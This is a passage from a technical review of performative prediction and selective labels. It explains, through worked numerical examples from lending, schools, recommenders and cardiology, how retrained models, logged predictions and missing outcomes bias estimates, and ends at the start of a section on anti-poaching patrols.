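Gao and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated loan market. The lender charges higher interest when its model predicts more risk, which drives away safer borrowers and leaves a riskier group in the next dataset. They ran 10,000 simulations with strong feedback and 10,000 new records per round. Each method produced intervals that were supposed to contain the target 95% of the time:

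| Method | Contained the noise-free model for that round | Contained the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| One round of training, no allowance for feedback | 95.0% | 4.4% |
| 20 rounds, ignoring inherited error | 88.8% | 92.1% |
| 20 rounds, including inherited error | 94.7% | 96.6% |

The interval after one round was accurate for that round's model, but it almost never contained the stable model that retraining would eventually reach. Ignoring error inherited from earlier rounds made later intervals too narrow. This error made almost no difference when feedback was mild, or in a simulation based on data about school students, but in both cases intervals from a single round still missed the stable model about a fifth of the time.

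Noise affects the two-step method more than it affects retraining, because the method divides one small change by another. Suppose sampling gives each retrained prediction a standard error of 0.05 minutes. If the starting prediction is 0, the estimate of β from the first two retrainings has a standard error of about 0.07. Three rounds later, when the change in the denominator should be only 0.125, the standard error is about 0.57, which is larger than β. The standard error of the recovered signal is then about 1 minute, as large as the signal.

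If many videos have the same β, the analyst can combine their changes, as Hardt's formula does. This reduces random error but can introduce a bias. If a prediction is too high by chance, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small. Once retraining has settled and only noise moves the predictions, the combined ratio tends to −(1 − β)/2. For β = 0.5 this is −0.25, so the analyst would conclude that promotion reduces watch time. To reduce this bias, the analyst could use the early rounds, when the predictions still change by much more than the noise. Averaging the later models, as *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) does, gives a more precise estimate of the stable model but does not separate the signal from the feedback.

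Gao and colleagues measure feedback more directly. When they do not already know how the data respond to the current model, they also deploy slightly altered versions of it, one for each parameter, and compare the resulting data. Noise hides the effects of alterations that are too small, but if the alterations are too large, the comparison no longer measures the response close to the current model.

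Their intervals are for the stable model, so in the watch-time example they would narrow around 2 minutes, not 1. But similar alterations could recover the signal after retraining has settled. Suppose the platform displays a video to a random group of viewers as if it had predicted 2.4 minutes, and to everyone else as if it had predicted 2. If the first group watches for 2.2 minutes on average and the others for 2, then β = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the signal is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Both groups watch during the same period, so a drift in the signal affects them equally.

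## When do logged predictions reveal their own effect on outcomes?

Measuring feedback from successive retrainings requires records from several deployed models, but an organisation may have records from only one. If it stored each prediction with the person's features and outcome, it can sometimes use those records to measure how much the predictions changed the outcomes.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this is possible. Their target is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ:

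M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

The "do" marks an intervention. We want to know what would happen if a bank gave these applicants a risk score of 30%, regardless of the score its model would have produced.

An analyst who knows M can evaluate a new model before anyone deploys it, by computing the model's prediction for each person and using M to find the expected outcome. In Hardt's equation for retraining, M(x, ŷ) = s(x) + βŷ, so knowing M also gives the stable signal s(x).

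To estimate M, Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors train a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the logged prediction, a method they call "predicting from predictions". This is ordinary supervised learning, but the fitted function can match the data well and still not be M.

### Several explanations for the same records

Suppose that each person has one feature x, the deployed model always predicts 2x, and outcomes rise by 3 for each unit of x. The analyst fits a second model of the form ax + bŷ. Because ŷ is always 2x, every pair with a + 2b = 3 fits perfectly:

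| Explanation | a | b | Average outcome in the records | Forecast if a new model predicts x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 3 | 0 | 3x | 3x |
| Part prediction | 1 | 1 | 3x | 2x |
| All prediction | 0 | 1.5 | 3x | 1.5x |

The stable signal could be 3x, x or zero.

The same problem arises with any deployed model f, linear or not, that always gives the same prediction for the same features. The function M(x, f(x)) does not use the logged prediction, yet it fits the records exactly as well as M does. The two functions differ once a new model gives people different predictions. This is a lack of overlap. Everyone with x = 1 received a prediction of 2, so no record shows what happens to such a person after a prediction of 1.

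### The cost of leaving predictions out

Many analysts would fit outcomes to features and omit the prediction. In the example, they would forecast an outcome of 3x under any new model. If the "part prediction" explanation is true, the outcome under the new model is 2x, and the forecast is wrong by x.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this error for a linear effect of strength β. Let d² be the average squared difference between the old and new models' predictions. If the features-only model fits the old data perfectly, and the curvature of the loss as the outcome changes lies between μ and L, then

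(μ/2)β²d² ≤ extra loss under the new model ≤ (L/2)β²d².

For squared error, μ and L both equal 2, so the extra loss is exactly β²d². Doubling either the feedback strength β or the gap d between the models quadruples it. The extra loss is zero on held-out records from the old deployment and after retraining has reached a performatively stable model, because d is zero in both cases.

### Three ways to separate the effects

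Randomly varying the predictions is the most dependable way to identify M. Suppose the system adds or subtracts 0.5 at random, so that people with x = 1 receive a prediction of 1.5 or 2.5. If the features alone determine the average outcome, it is 3 in both groups. If each unit of prediction adds one unit to the outcome, the averages are 2.5 and 3.5, respectively.

This comparison needs no assumption about the shape of M, but it identifies M only at predictions that similar people could have received. No one in these records with x = 1 received a prediction of 1, which is what the new model would give them. Noise with a wider range would fill that gap. Some systems already add such noise to protect privacy, usually Laplace noise, which can take any value. An organisation can also randomise on purpose, but a lender that did so would be setting interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner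 and colleagues say regulation currently rules out. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests for detecting performative effects.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a less demanding goal that Kim and Perdomo proposed in 2023, which is to choose the best model from a simple family. If predictions are randomised, an analyst can do this with a simple approximation, however complicated M is.

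Without randomness, M is still identifiable if the deployed model is more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the direct effect of x is a straight line, ax, and the prediction adds b times its value to the average outcome. If the model predicts 2x + x² and outcomes average 3x + x², the x² in the outcomes can only have come through the prediction, so b = 1. The prediction then accounts for 2x of the 3x, which leaves a = 1.

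Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this condition overparameterization. In its basic form, the prediction must have a linear effect, and the deployed model must not be a multiple of any function the analyst allows for the direct effect. If the analyst allowed the direct effect to include x², a direct effect of 3x + x² with b = 0 would fit equally well.

They find the condition plausible because modern models are often more flexible than the relationships they describe. But developers train models to match outcomes, so a curve in the predictions may reflect a real curve in the relationship being modeled. A model that had learned the direct effect perfectly would not meet the condition. The method therefore relies on the deployed model's errors, and the analyst needs another source to confirm that they are errors. Single-visit wildlife surveys have the same weakness, because their estimates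 depend on an assumed curve.

Discrete predictions offer a third way to measure this effect. Suppose each student has a continuous risk score, but the school sees only whether the student is labeled "high risk". Students just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical apart from the label. If graduation rates would otherwise change smoothly with the score, a jump at the cutoff is the effect of the label. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design.

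On its own, that design gives the effect only for students near the cutoff. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify M for everyone by also assuming that the effects of the features and the label add together. Under this assumption, if the label raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points at the cutoff, it does so for every student. No one can test this from the records for students far below the cutoff, because all of them received the label.

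### Risk labels in Wisconsin schools

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) applied a regression-discontinuity design to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. It labelled a student high risk if the estimate plus a margin of about 0.03 fell below 0.785. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first.

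A simple comparison would make the label look harmful. Fewer than 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, against nearly 97% of low-risk students. But the system gave the high-risk label to students who were already less likely to graduate. The researchers instead compared students whose adjusted scores were within 0.01 of a cutoff:

| Change of label | Students compared | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
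|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both estimates suggest that the labels helped, but both are also consistent with no effect. The jump in Wisconsin graduation rates that Farina and Perdomo cite is therefore plausible but not established. The system had scored about 215,000 students whose outcomes were known, but fewer than 1% of that number were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to use. A design that compares only near-identical people needs a very large dataset to detect a modest effect.

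The scores also consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. For example, about 80% of white students with scores of about 0.35 graduated on time. Successful help for high-risk students could produce this gap, but so could a badly calibrated model. The effect at the cutoff is far smaller than the gap, which suggests poor calibration, though help may have worked better for students with scores well below the cutoff.

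### Tests on simulated effects

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested whether ordinary supervised learning can recover M, using features from 195,665 Californian records in 2018 census data on income. They fitted one predictor to the real incomes and a very different one to randomly shuffled incomes. They then generated outcomes by adding a linear function of the features, β times the prediction, and random noise. They trained the second-stage model on outcomes generated under the first predictor and tested it on outcomes generated under the other.

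When the first predictor was linear and had no randomness, adding its predictions as an input made the forecasts worse, because the second-stage model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. The average outcome under a prediction f is s + βf, where s is the direct effect of the features and β is the strength of the prediction's effect. The first predictor was close to s, so outcomes in the training data were about (1 + β)s. Under a new prediction f, a features-only model forecasts (1 + β)s, an error of |β(s − f)|. The model that uses the logged predictions forecasts (1 + β)f, an error of |s − f|, which is twice as large when β = 0.5.

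The researchers then tested three separate changes to the first predictor: adding random noise, including squares and products of the features, and rounding the predictions to four values. In each case, the second-stage model did about as well as one trained on data from the new deployment, while the features-only model's error still grew with β.

Further simulations varied how strongly each condition held. When a neural network with three hidden units represented the direct effect, logged predictions became clearly useful once the deployed network had more than three such units. With 200,000 records, even a little random noise was enough to reveal the predictions' effect on outcomes. With 5,000 records, the error and its variability grew with the distance between the old and new models. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend updating a deployed model in small steps.

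They also tested yes-or-no predictions on income, travel time and credit data, using a second-stage model of the wrong form. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained under the new deployment until the old and new predictions became almost unrelated. When feedback was very weak, including the predictions slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers built the effects into all of these experiments, and in most they gave the second-stage model the correct form. The results show that the method works when its conditions hold, but not how often real systems meet those conditions.

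### Shocks from outside the platform

In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found another source of variation for platforms that interact with the same users repeatedly. Their method uses outside events that change what people watch, and it requires no randomness in the platform's own actions.

Suppose a video platform sets each viewer's weekly number of political recommendations to their hours of political viewing that week plus half of last week's recommendations. Two viewers normally watch 4 hours and receive 8 recommendations. An election pushes the second viewer to 10 hours, so they receive 10 + 4 = 14 recommendations. The next week both watch 4 hours, but the first receives 4 + 4 = 8 recommendations and the second receives 4 + 7 = 11. If the second viewer then watches 1.5 hours more than the first in the following week, each extra recommendation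 added half an hour of viewing.

Viewing habits tend to carry over, so it takes another shock for the second viewer to return to 4 hours. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the general case, two consecutive shocks are enough to reveal the predictions' effect if the shocks can take any size and the platform responds to them, but one shock may not be enough. If all the relationships are linear, one shock can be enough with a longer record.

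The comparison assumes that the election affects later viewing only through the current week's viewing and recommendations. If the election left the second viewer with a lasting interest in politics, the analyst would wrongly attribute the effect of that interest to the recommendations.

In a simulation, Cheng and colleagues estimated one user's average rating after recommendations on a given topic. The estimate was 4.74 when the recommender kept updating, and the true value was about 4.76. The estimate was further off when the recommender's weights were fixed. When the analysis allowed for the user's full three-step memory, some combinations of past ratings and recommendations had no data, even after 751 steps.

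### What the records must contain

All three methods from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require the predictions that people received. An organisation that kept the old model and its inputs can recompute the model's predictions, but it can't recover any random noise or manual changes applied to them. Public benchmark datasets rarely include predictions from a deployed model.

It also helps to record what people did with each prediction. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, use such records to estimate what would happen with no system at all. Suppose that, for one kind of patient, a hospital's alerts lead doctors to treat 80%. Of the treated patients 10% die, and of the untreated 30%, so 14% die overall. The hospital also asks doctors what they would do before showing them the alert, and they would treat only 30%.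 Without the system, deaths would be

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%.

The correction works if the alert affects survival only through treatment, and if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features are otherwise comparable. It also needs overlap, meaning that the records include both treated and untreated patients with similar features. In a simulation by Boeken and colleagues, an intervention prevents the bad outcome in every case that the model flags, and bad outcomes fall from about half of all cases to about 3%. A model retrained on those records rates the flagged cases as safe, and deploying it would raise bad outcomes by an estimated 47 percentage points. The correction avoids this. But every flagged case receives the intervention while the first model runs, so the correction has to extrapolate from a fitted curve to untreated flagged cases, which the records do not contain.

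Wisconsin could not have used this method. Its system ran from 2012 to 2023, but Liu and colleagues report that no one systematically recorded what help students received in response to their scores.

An unrecorded factor that affects both the prediction and the outcome can bias the estimate of the prediction's effect. Suppose a nurse raises the risk score of patients who look unwell, without recording why. Two patients with identical recorded features then have different scores, which looks like useful random variation. The patient with the higher score is more likely to die, so the analyst could conclude that high scores cause deaths. The analyst has to find out what produced such differences before using them. A hidden cause of both the features and the outcome is less of a problem, as long as the prediction depends only on recorded features and chance.

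The method also assumes that deployment does not change the features. Suppose applicants with two credit cards used to default 10% of the time, but riskier applicants now close cards until they have only two. Applicants with two cards are then a riskier group than before, so the old estimate of M no longer applies.

Finally, one person's prediction must not affect another person's outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives car navigation as a case that breaks this rule, because a driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to everyone else. A side street that may save time for one car may become blocked if the system sends a thousand cars down it.

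Logged data can sometimes capture such spillovers anyway. Suppose each unit of a person's own prediction adds 0.5 to their outcome, and each unit of their friends' average prediction adds another 0.3. If friends are so alike that they always receive the same prediction, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the fitted effect is 0.8. This correctly measures the effect of replacing the model for everyone, provided that the new model also gives friends the same prediction. If independent noise were added to each person's prediction, friends' predictions would no longer match. The fitted effect would then be 0.5, the effect of changing one person's prediction while everyone else's stays the same.

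## What can be learned about cases the model left unlabelled?

Logged predictions can be used to measure their own effect only if the log also contains outcomes, and selective labels leave some outcomes missing. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty for anyone testing an AI system on data from the decisions it is meant to improve.

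Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and sees whether those 600 repay. Testing a model on them shows how well it predicts repayment among people like them. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that, even with unlimited data, the error rate among accepted applicants can differ from the error rate among all applicants.

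Fairness tests can fail in the same way. One common test compares groups by the share of creditworthy applicants that the lender accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes that this share is 100% in every group if the lender looks only at people it accepted. A lender that accepted 90% of creditworthy men and 30% of creditworthy women would still pass the test.

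### Weighting by the chance of exposure

Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or posts that each user sees, constantly produce selective labels because people cannot click on something the service never showed them. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, call this distortion exposure bias. They correct it with inverse propensity weighting, the method used in the housing example to get an estimate of 600 from 30 random findings.

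Suppose a service wants to know how many of its 1,000 users would like a new action film. It is much more likely to show the film to action fans:

| | Action fans | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of seeing the film | 80% | 10% |
| Saw it | 400 | 50 |
| Saw it and liked it | 320 | 10 |
| Liked it, divided by the chance of seeing it | 400 | 100 |

Of the 450 people who saw the film, 330 (73%) liked it. The weighted counts in the last row add up to 500 users, or 50%, which is correct because 80% of the fans and 20% of the others would like the film.

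The method works for any mix of users. Let y be 1 if a user would like the film and 0 if not, let o be 1 if the service shows it to them and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that it does. The user's weighted record is oy/p. On average o equals p, so the record averages p × y/p = y. Developers can replace y with a model's prediction error and train the model on the weighted errors as if every user had been shown every film.

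Small propensities make the estimate noisy. In the example, ten people count as 100, and the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. If the service showed the film to only 1% of the other users, on average one of them would see it and like it. That person would count as 100 people, and the standard error would be about 10 points.

Raja and Vats simulated a service with 200 items and 5,000 recommendations, in which the most popular item was about 148 times as likely to appear as the least popular. At those odds, the least popular item would appear less than once on average. They got steadier estimates by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, though this introduces a small bias.

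Another way to reduce the noise is to have a second model guess the missing outcomes and use weighting only to correct its guesses. Li (2026), in *PUID*, gives the formula, which for the film would be

guess + o × (y − guess) / p.

If the model predicts that 60% of fans and 30% of the others would like the film, its predictions add up to 450 users. Among fans who saw the film, 320 liked it and the model predicted 240. Dividing the difference by their propensity adds 80/0.8 = 100. Among the others who saw it, 10 liked it and the model predicted 15, which subtracts 5/0.1 = 50. The total is 500 again. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

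Few researchers have tested whether such corrections keep working when the service retrains on its own data. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found 24 studies that tested a correction over several rounds of retraining or on live users. They cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model. They also cite simulations in which corrections worked at first but later failed.

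### Two conditions for weighting

Unless a random draw selected the cases, the analyst has to estimate propensities from recorded features. That works only if no unrecorded cause affects both the selection and the outcome.

Imagine that the 1,000 loan applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and finds 500 reassuring and 500 worrying, but does not record these impressions. The officer accepts 90% of the reassuring applicants, of whom 96% repay, and 30% of the worrying ones, of whom 72% repay. This gives 600 loans and 540 repayments, as before. Based on the files alone, everyone had a 60% chance of acceptance, so weighting gives 540/0.6 = 900 repayments, or 90%. That is the same as the unweighted rate among borrowers, but the true rate is 84%. An analyst who knew the officer's impressions could have recovered the true rate by weighting each group separately, which gives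 432/0.9 + 108/0.3 = 840 repayments.

The doubly robust estimator fails here too. Li gives the example of a user's salary, which a shopping service may not know but which can affect both what people look at and how they rate it. Li assumes a limit on how far each true propensity can be from its estimate, and trains for the worst case within that limit. To set the limits, Li assumes that hidden causes matter little wherever recorded features already predict exposure well, which the service cannot confirm from its own records.

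Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every case has some chance of being labelled, and a fixed cutoff removes it. If the lender accepts only applicants with a credit score of at least 600, an applicant with a score of 590 has a propensity of zero, and the formula would divide by zero. A recommender that always shows each user its ten top-rated films also gives every other film a propensity of zero.

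Loan officers and cutoffs therefore tend to violate different conditions. Officers act on unrecorded impressions, but their decisions vary enough that most kinds of applicant have some chance of getting a loan. Applicants below a cutoff have no chance, although the cutoff uses only recorded inputs.

Old data can restore some overlap if the lender has changed its policy. Valdrighi and colleagues pool everyone whom any earlier policy accepted. An applicant with a 10% chance of acceptance under each of three policies has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of being accepted by at least one. But if no past cutoff was below 550, the pool contains nobody with a score below 550.

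Human decisions can also lack overlap when experts agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail even if the data contain every relevant cause. According to Chen and colleagues, its solution is to fill in a bad outcome for the kinds of cases that experts consistently reject. This helps if the experts are right, but it turns any prejudice they share into training labels.

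### The range that remains

Without either condition, the lender can still put limits on the overall repayment rate. If none of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, the rate is 540/1,000 = 54%. If all 400 would have, it is 940/1,000 = 94%. Every rate in between fits the records equally well. The range is 40 points wide because the lender rejected 40% of applicants.

Even a wide range of possible values can be enough to settle some decisions. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) examine whether a different algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without being less fair. For one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness, they show how to detect that the current algorithm is inferior whatever the missing labels are, and how to then construct a single replacement that is better for every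 possible set of those labels.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows the range by letting the analyst limit how far rejected cases can differ from accepted cases with the same features. Suppose 90% of accepted applicants repaid, and the lender is confident that the rate among rejected applicants would have been no higher and at most 30 percentage points lower. Then between 240 and 360 of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, and the overall rate is between 78% and 90%. The analyst can base the limit on other data, such as whether rejected applicants defaulted on another lender's loan.

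The lender can also calculate how much worse rejected applicants would have to be to make a claim false. For at least 80% of all applicants to repay, at least 260 of the 400 rejected applicants, or 65%, would have to repay. The claim therefore holds unless the repayment rate among rejected applicants is more than 25 percentage points lower than among accepted ones. Rambachan and colleagues call such a threshold a breakdown level.

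They applied the idea to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded causes, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong the unrecorded causes would need to be for this gap to disappear. The bank would still have to judge whether causes that strong are plausible.

### Comparing decision-makers

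If several people make the decisions, an applicant whom one of them refused might have got the loan from a colleague. Suppose the lender assigns applicants to officers at random:

| Officer | Applicants | Accepted | Repaid | Possible overall repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 540 | 54% to 94% |
| B | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 50% to 80% |

Because the assignment is random, both groups have the same true rate apart from chance. That rate must be in both ranges, so it is between 54% and 80%. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit give the narrowest range the data can support.

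This method can work even when officers act on unrecorded impressions, but only if they receive comparable applicants, accept different shares or kinds of them, and affect repayment only through the decision itself. If officer A coached borrowers who fell behind, A's repayment figures would not apply to officer B's applicants.

An exact figure requires a much stronger assumption. Suppose officer C accepts 800 of another 1,000 applicants, and 680 repay. Compared with A, C makes 200 more loans and gets 140 more repayments, a ratio of 70%. If C's chance of accepting an applicant is 20 percentage points higher than A's, whatever the applicant's unrecorded qualities, then the extra 200 borrowers are a cross-section of all applicants and the overall repayment rate is 70%. In practice, a lenient officer's extra loans are more likely to go to borderline applicants. Chen and colleagues consider the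 general form of this assumption too strong for many applications.

Some other methods assume that a lenient decision-maker accepts everyone a strict one would. Officers A and B do not fit this assumption, since B makes 100 more loans than A but gets 40 fewer repayments. Rambachan and colleagues consider the assumption particularly unlikely when organisations assign decision-makers at random. Decision-makers can also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* cites a study in which radiologists who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. The range in the table does not depend on this assumption about leniency.

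*The Selective Labels Problem* compares a model with human judges by a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, so the outcomes of those 900 are known. To compare the model with a judge who released 600 of 1,000, the analyst removes the 300 of those 900 defendants whom the model scores as riskiest. The analyst then counts how many of the remaining 600 failed to return to court, and compares that with the number who failed to return among the 600 the stricter judge released.

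Contraction cannot test a model that would release more than 900 people. It also leaves out the 100 people the lenient judge detained, though the model might have released some of them. Rambachan and colleagues therefore describe its result as one point in a range of possible values.

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They hid some outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated officers, who relied partly on information missing from the files. The more the officers relied on this information, the more the methods improved on training with visible labels alone. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as no correction. The method based on ranges did better than the exact method even when the latter's assumption held, perhaps because the exact formula divides one noisy estimate by another.

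### Retraining on accepted cases

A lender with one model and a fixed cutoff has no second decision-maker to compare against. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (October 2026) examines what happens if such a lender keeps retraining on the applicants it accepts.

It begins with a population in which everyone would repay. Each applicant has one feature x, which is 1 for 10% of people and −1 for the other 90%. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and some limit B, and predicts repayment with probability

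1 / (1 + e^−θx).

The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

Raising θ improves the predictions for people with x = 1 and worsens them for everyone else. The second group is larger, so the best value for the whole population is θ = 0, where the model predicts 50% for everyone. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ up to B, the farthest it can get from the best value.

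With B = 3, the model gives 90% of the population a repayment probability of about 5%, although all of them would repay. The average log loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, is 2.75 over the whole population, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. Among accepted applicants it is only 0.05, and retraining does not change the model.

Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so selection alone causes the error. The model is deliberately too crude to give both groups a high probability at any value of θ. The example proves how large the error can be, but a typical lender's error could be much smaller.

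The paper's remedy keeps rejected applicants in the training data. The lender knows their features, and it assumes a range for their probability of repayment. It uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and a worst-case loss for rejected ones. If α is the probability of repayment, the expected loss is

α × (loss if they repay) + (1 − α) × (loss if they default).

The expected loss is a straight line in α, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. For example, if the model predicts a 20% chance of repayment, its log loss is 1.61 for someone who would repay and 0.22 for someone who would default. If the true probability is between 10% and 40%, the expected loss is 0.36 at the low end and 0.78, the worst case, at the high end. The paper minimises a smooth formula that is always above the worst case, because this is easier than minimising the worst case directly.

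Retraining with this loss stays near the stable model that the lender would reach with every label, provided that εL/γ is below 1, the convergence condition for retraining with every label. If the missing labels can move the model by at most κ in one round, the eventual distance is at most κ/(1 − εL/γ). With κ = 0.1, this bound is 0.2 if εL/γ is 0.5, and 2 if it is 0.95. The paper proves the bound but does not prove that the model converges.

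A range of 0 to 100% is always valid but not very informative. The paper narrows it by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance of repaying changes by at most 2 percentage points for each point of credit score, and 70% of accepted applicants with a score of 600 repay. Then the repayment rate at a score of 590 is between 50% and 90%. At 565 or below, the range is again 0 to 100%.

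The paper tests this approach in a simulated loan market based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Each applicant's score rises or falls depending on their chance of repaying and on the model's prediction. By the end, the assumed range for rejected applicants ran from 16% to 24% on average. Robust retraining ended closer to the full-label stable model than any competing method did, and its loss was close to that of retraining with every label.

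Training only on accepted applicants gave a worse result, and adding labels from earlier rounds hardly helped. The doubly robust estimator, which needs overlap, diverged.

These results assume that the lender knows the smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the probability can change between similar applicants. Its true value in the simulation was 0.15. The paper also reports what happens with other values:

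| Constant used | Distance from the stable model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.1125 | 0.187 | 0.336 |
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.1875 | 0.241 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| 0.287 (estimated from random acceptances) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

Constants that were too low gave better results here because they made the ranges narrower. But the true probability can then fall outside the range, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. The loss hardly changed in any row, so a mistake in the constant would have made little difference to this lender.

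According to the paper, a lender with a strict cutoff cannot learn the constant from accepted applicants alone, because two repayment curves can be identical above a score of 600 and differ below it. One might decline gradually while the other drops to zero at 599. An expert could supply a cautious upper limit for the constant, or the lender could estimate one by accepting some applicants at random. In simulations, the estimated upper limit averaged 0.457 with 200 random acceptances, three times the true constant. It fell to 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. These estimates assume a logistic curve, which the simulated applicants did not follow exactly.

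### When doctors see more than the model

An unrecorded cause can bias an average. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that it can also reverse a model's ranking, so that the patients the model rates as safest are in the most danger.

They studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. Doctors confirm the condition by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, but only in patients they select. Some forms of the condition show clearly on an ECG, but one form, unstable angina, may not. If the ECG looks normal, doctors order the catheter test mainly when symptoms or blood results worry them.

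An example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose 10% of all patients have a form of the disease that ECGs cannot show, and another 30% of those with abnormal ECGs have a form that they can. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among patients with normal ECGs, they test 80% of those with the disease, because of their symptoms, and 5% of the rest:

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
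| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Tested | 125 | 900 |
| Disease rate among tested patients | 64% | 40% |
| Disease rate among untested patients | 2% | 40% |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that a normal ECG means higher risk in its data, but among untested patients a normal ECG means lower risk.

Schubert and colleagues found this pattern at a US hospital. They trained three ECG models on patients who had the catheter test, to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. Among tested patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Among untested patients, the models scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events in the next 30 days.

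The researchers then trained separate models for each form of the condition, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, and tried them on the US hospital's untested patients. The models for three kinds of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709, the model for unstable angina scored 0.310, and a model for all forms together scored 0.517. A serious cardiac event occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients whom the unstable angina model rated lowest, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated highest.

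This evidence is indirect, because untested patients have no catheter results. A cardiac event can have other causes, and not every missed case leads to one. The unstable angina model also ranked the tested US patients backwards on this outcome, with a score of 0.402, so it failed on both tested and untested patients. It was trained only on patients whom doctors had selected for the procedure, which could explain both results.

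Schubert and colleagues tested corrections in a simulation where they knew every patient's testing probability. Without correction, the AUROC among untested patients was 0.378, and weighting by the ECG alone left it unchanged. In the example, such weighting would make tested patients with normal ECGs count for more, but 64% of them would still have the disease. Weighting by the true testing probabilities, which depended on what the doctors knew, raised the AUROC to 0.638. In the example, it would make the 80 tested patients with the disease count as 100 and the 45 without it count as 900, which gives the correct rate of 10%.

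Training only on disease that shows on an ECG also gave 0.638, without any weighting. The resulting model ranked patients usefully, but its probabilities were less accurate because they left out disease that ECGs cannot show. To estimate the probability of that disease in untested patients, a hospital would need a record of the symptoms and results that led doctors to order each test.

Sometimes a medical decision makes the label impossible to obtain. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, doctors limited or withdrew treatment, or another fatal condition intervened, so nobody knows whether they would have regained consciousness. If developers labelled all 1,429 as not recovering, a model would largely learn to predict when doctors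 stop treatment.

Three to five experts estimated each of the 1,429 patients' chance of recovery with continued treatment. When Shen and colleagues trained their model to agree more closely with these estimates, it generally became less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The estimates themselves cannot be checked, because no one knows how the 1,429 patients would have fared with continued treatment.

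## How can search effort and deterrence be estimated together in anti-poaching patrols?

Rangers patrolling a wildlife park find snares, the wire loops that poachers set to trap animals. Their patrols may also discourage poachers from setting more, whereas testing a patient for heart disease does not change whether the patient has it. Recorded poaching therefore depends on how much rangers patrol now, and true poaching may depend on how much they patrolled before.

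### What patrol records contain

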